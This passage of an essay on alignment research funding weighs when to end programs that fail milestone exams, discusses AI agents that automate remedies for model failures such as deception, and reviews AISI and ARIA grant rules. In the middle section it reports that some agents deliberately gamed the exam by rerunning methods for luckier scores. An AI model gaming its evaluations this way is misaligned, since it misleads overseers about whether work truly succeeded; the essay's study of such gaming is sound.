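The best argument for continuing a program that fails its test is that the payoff may be enormous and the test is imperfect. Suppose one program in five produces a tool that is right 80% of the time, and the rest produce tools that do no better than guessing. Without a retest, a program that fails still has about a 5% chance of having a good tool. Finishing it costs $2 million, so the funder should continue if a good tool is worth more than about $42 million. Anyone who thinks such a tool might help prevent a catastrophe will value it at far more than that.

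But a large payoff is also an argument for the other programs the funder could support. The useful comparison is how much the funder has to spend, on average, to get one good tool:

- **Finish programs that failed the exam.** This costs $2 million for a 4.8% chance, or about $42 million per good tool.
- **Start new programs and stop those that fail.** About 18% reach the second year, so each program costs $1.35 million on average. With a 16% chance of a good tool, that is about $8 million each.

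If the funder has limited money or researchers and other equally promising programs to support, stopping the program is therefore better, no matter how valuable a good tool would be. The case is stronger when researchers are scarce, because a team that continues with a failed method can't work on a better one. If the funder has money left over and no other good proposal, continuing may be right.

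This result depends on the exam coming late enough. Suppose only 40% of the tools that will eventually work are good enough to pass at month 12. A program that fails the exam still has a 13% chance of success, and finishing such programs costs about $15 million per good tool. Running new programs to the end without a gate costs the same, so the gate saves nothing. If even fewer good tools could pass, the funder should finish the programs that fail.

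People who expect very advanced AI within a few years often want faster decisions about whether to end projects. Short timelines favour ending a project early only if its researchers have time to make progress elsewhere. A new team that needs a year to catch up may be a poor replacement for one that narrowly missed a milestone.

### Cheaper tests from automated research

AI agents can run many more experiments than a human team can afford. In their study, Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Each remedy took about 30 minutes to train. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had earlier reported an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help.

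Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best remedy beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their ideas after seeing results and the humans could not.

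Cheap experiments let a funder ask for evidence sooner. AI investigators can also retake an exam, which people can't usefully do once they know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each investigation 16 times. Repetition reduces the effect of luck on an investigator's performance, but it doesn't make the models chosen for the exam more typical of real ones.

More attempts also mean more chances to pass by luck. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 remedies per failure. If 150 useless tools were tested on the 20-model exam, about three would pass. Some agents exploited this deliberately. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score. A fixed limit on retests is therefore important when another attempt takes almost no effort.

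Chen and colleagues sensibly required agents to describe each method before seeing its result, and never showed them the final benchmark for each failure. For all ten failures, the top remedy beat the untrained model on that benchmark. But the check for damage to other abilities was weak. Models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and they still passed because the check could reliably detect only larger drops.

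The biggest limitation is that agents need something to measure. Running more experiments won't help much if nobody has noticed a failure, or if the test for it poorly predicts real behaviour. Scannell and Bosley reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery.

### What funders publish about milestones

AISI's Alignment Project is one of the larger public sources of alignment grants. It offers up to £1 million per project, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million.

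UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out the payment rules. AISI pays teams monthly, after they have done the work and submitted a report on their milestones. At the end, it checks whether they have delivered the agreed outcomes. The guide doesn't state what result would end a project early, though individual agreements may be stricter. Under the published rules, a team could submit every report on time without running a test that its method might fail.

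ARIA came closer to planning for failure in its June 2025 call for Safeguarded AI. It encouraged applicants to list many research directions and told them to expect to drop most. It also required quarterly reports, but didn't ask applicants what result would make them drop a direction.

AISI could add a kill criterion without much extra work. Shortlisted applicants already spend four weeks improving their proposals with one of its research sponsors, and they could agree on an exam and a pass mark during that time. A panel independent of those sponsors then assesses the proposals, and it could approve the exam too. AISI says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.
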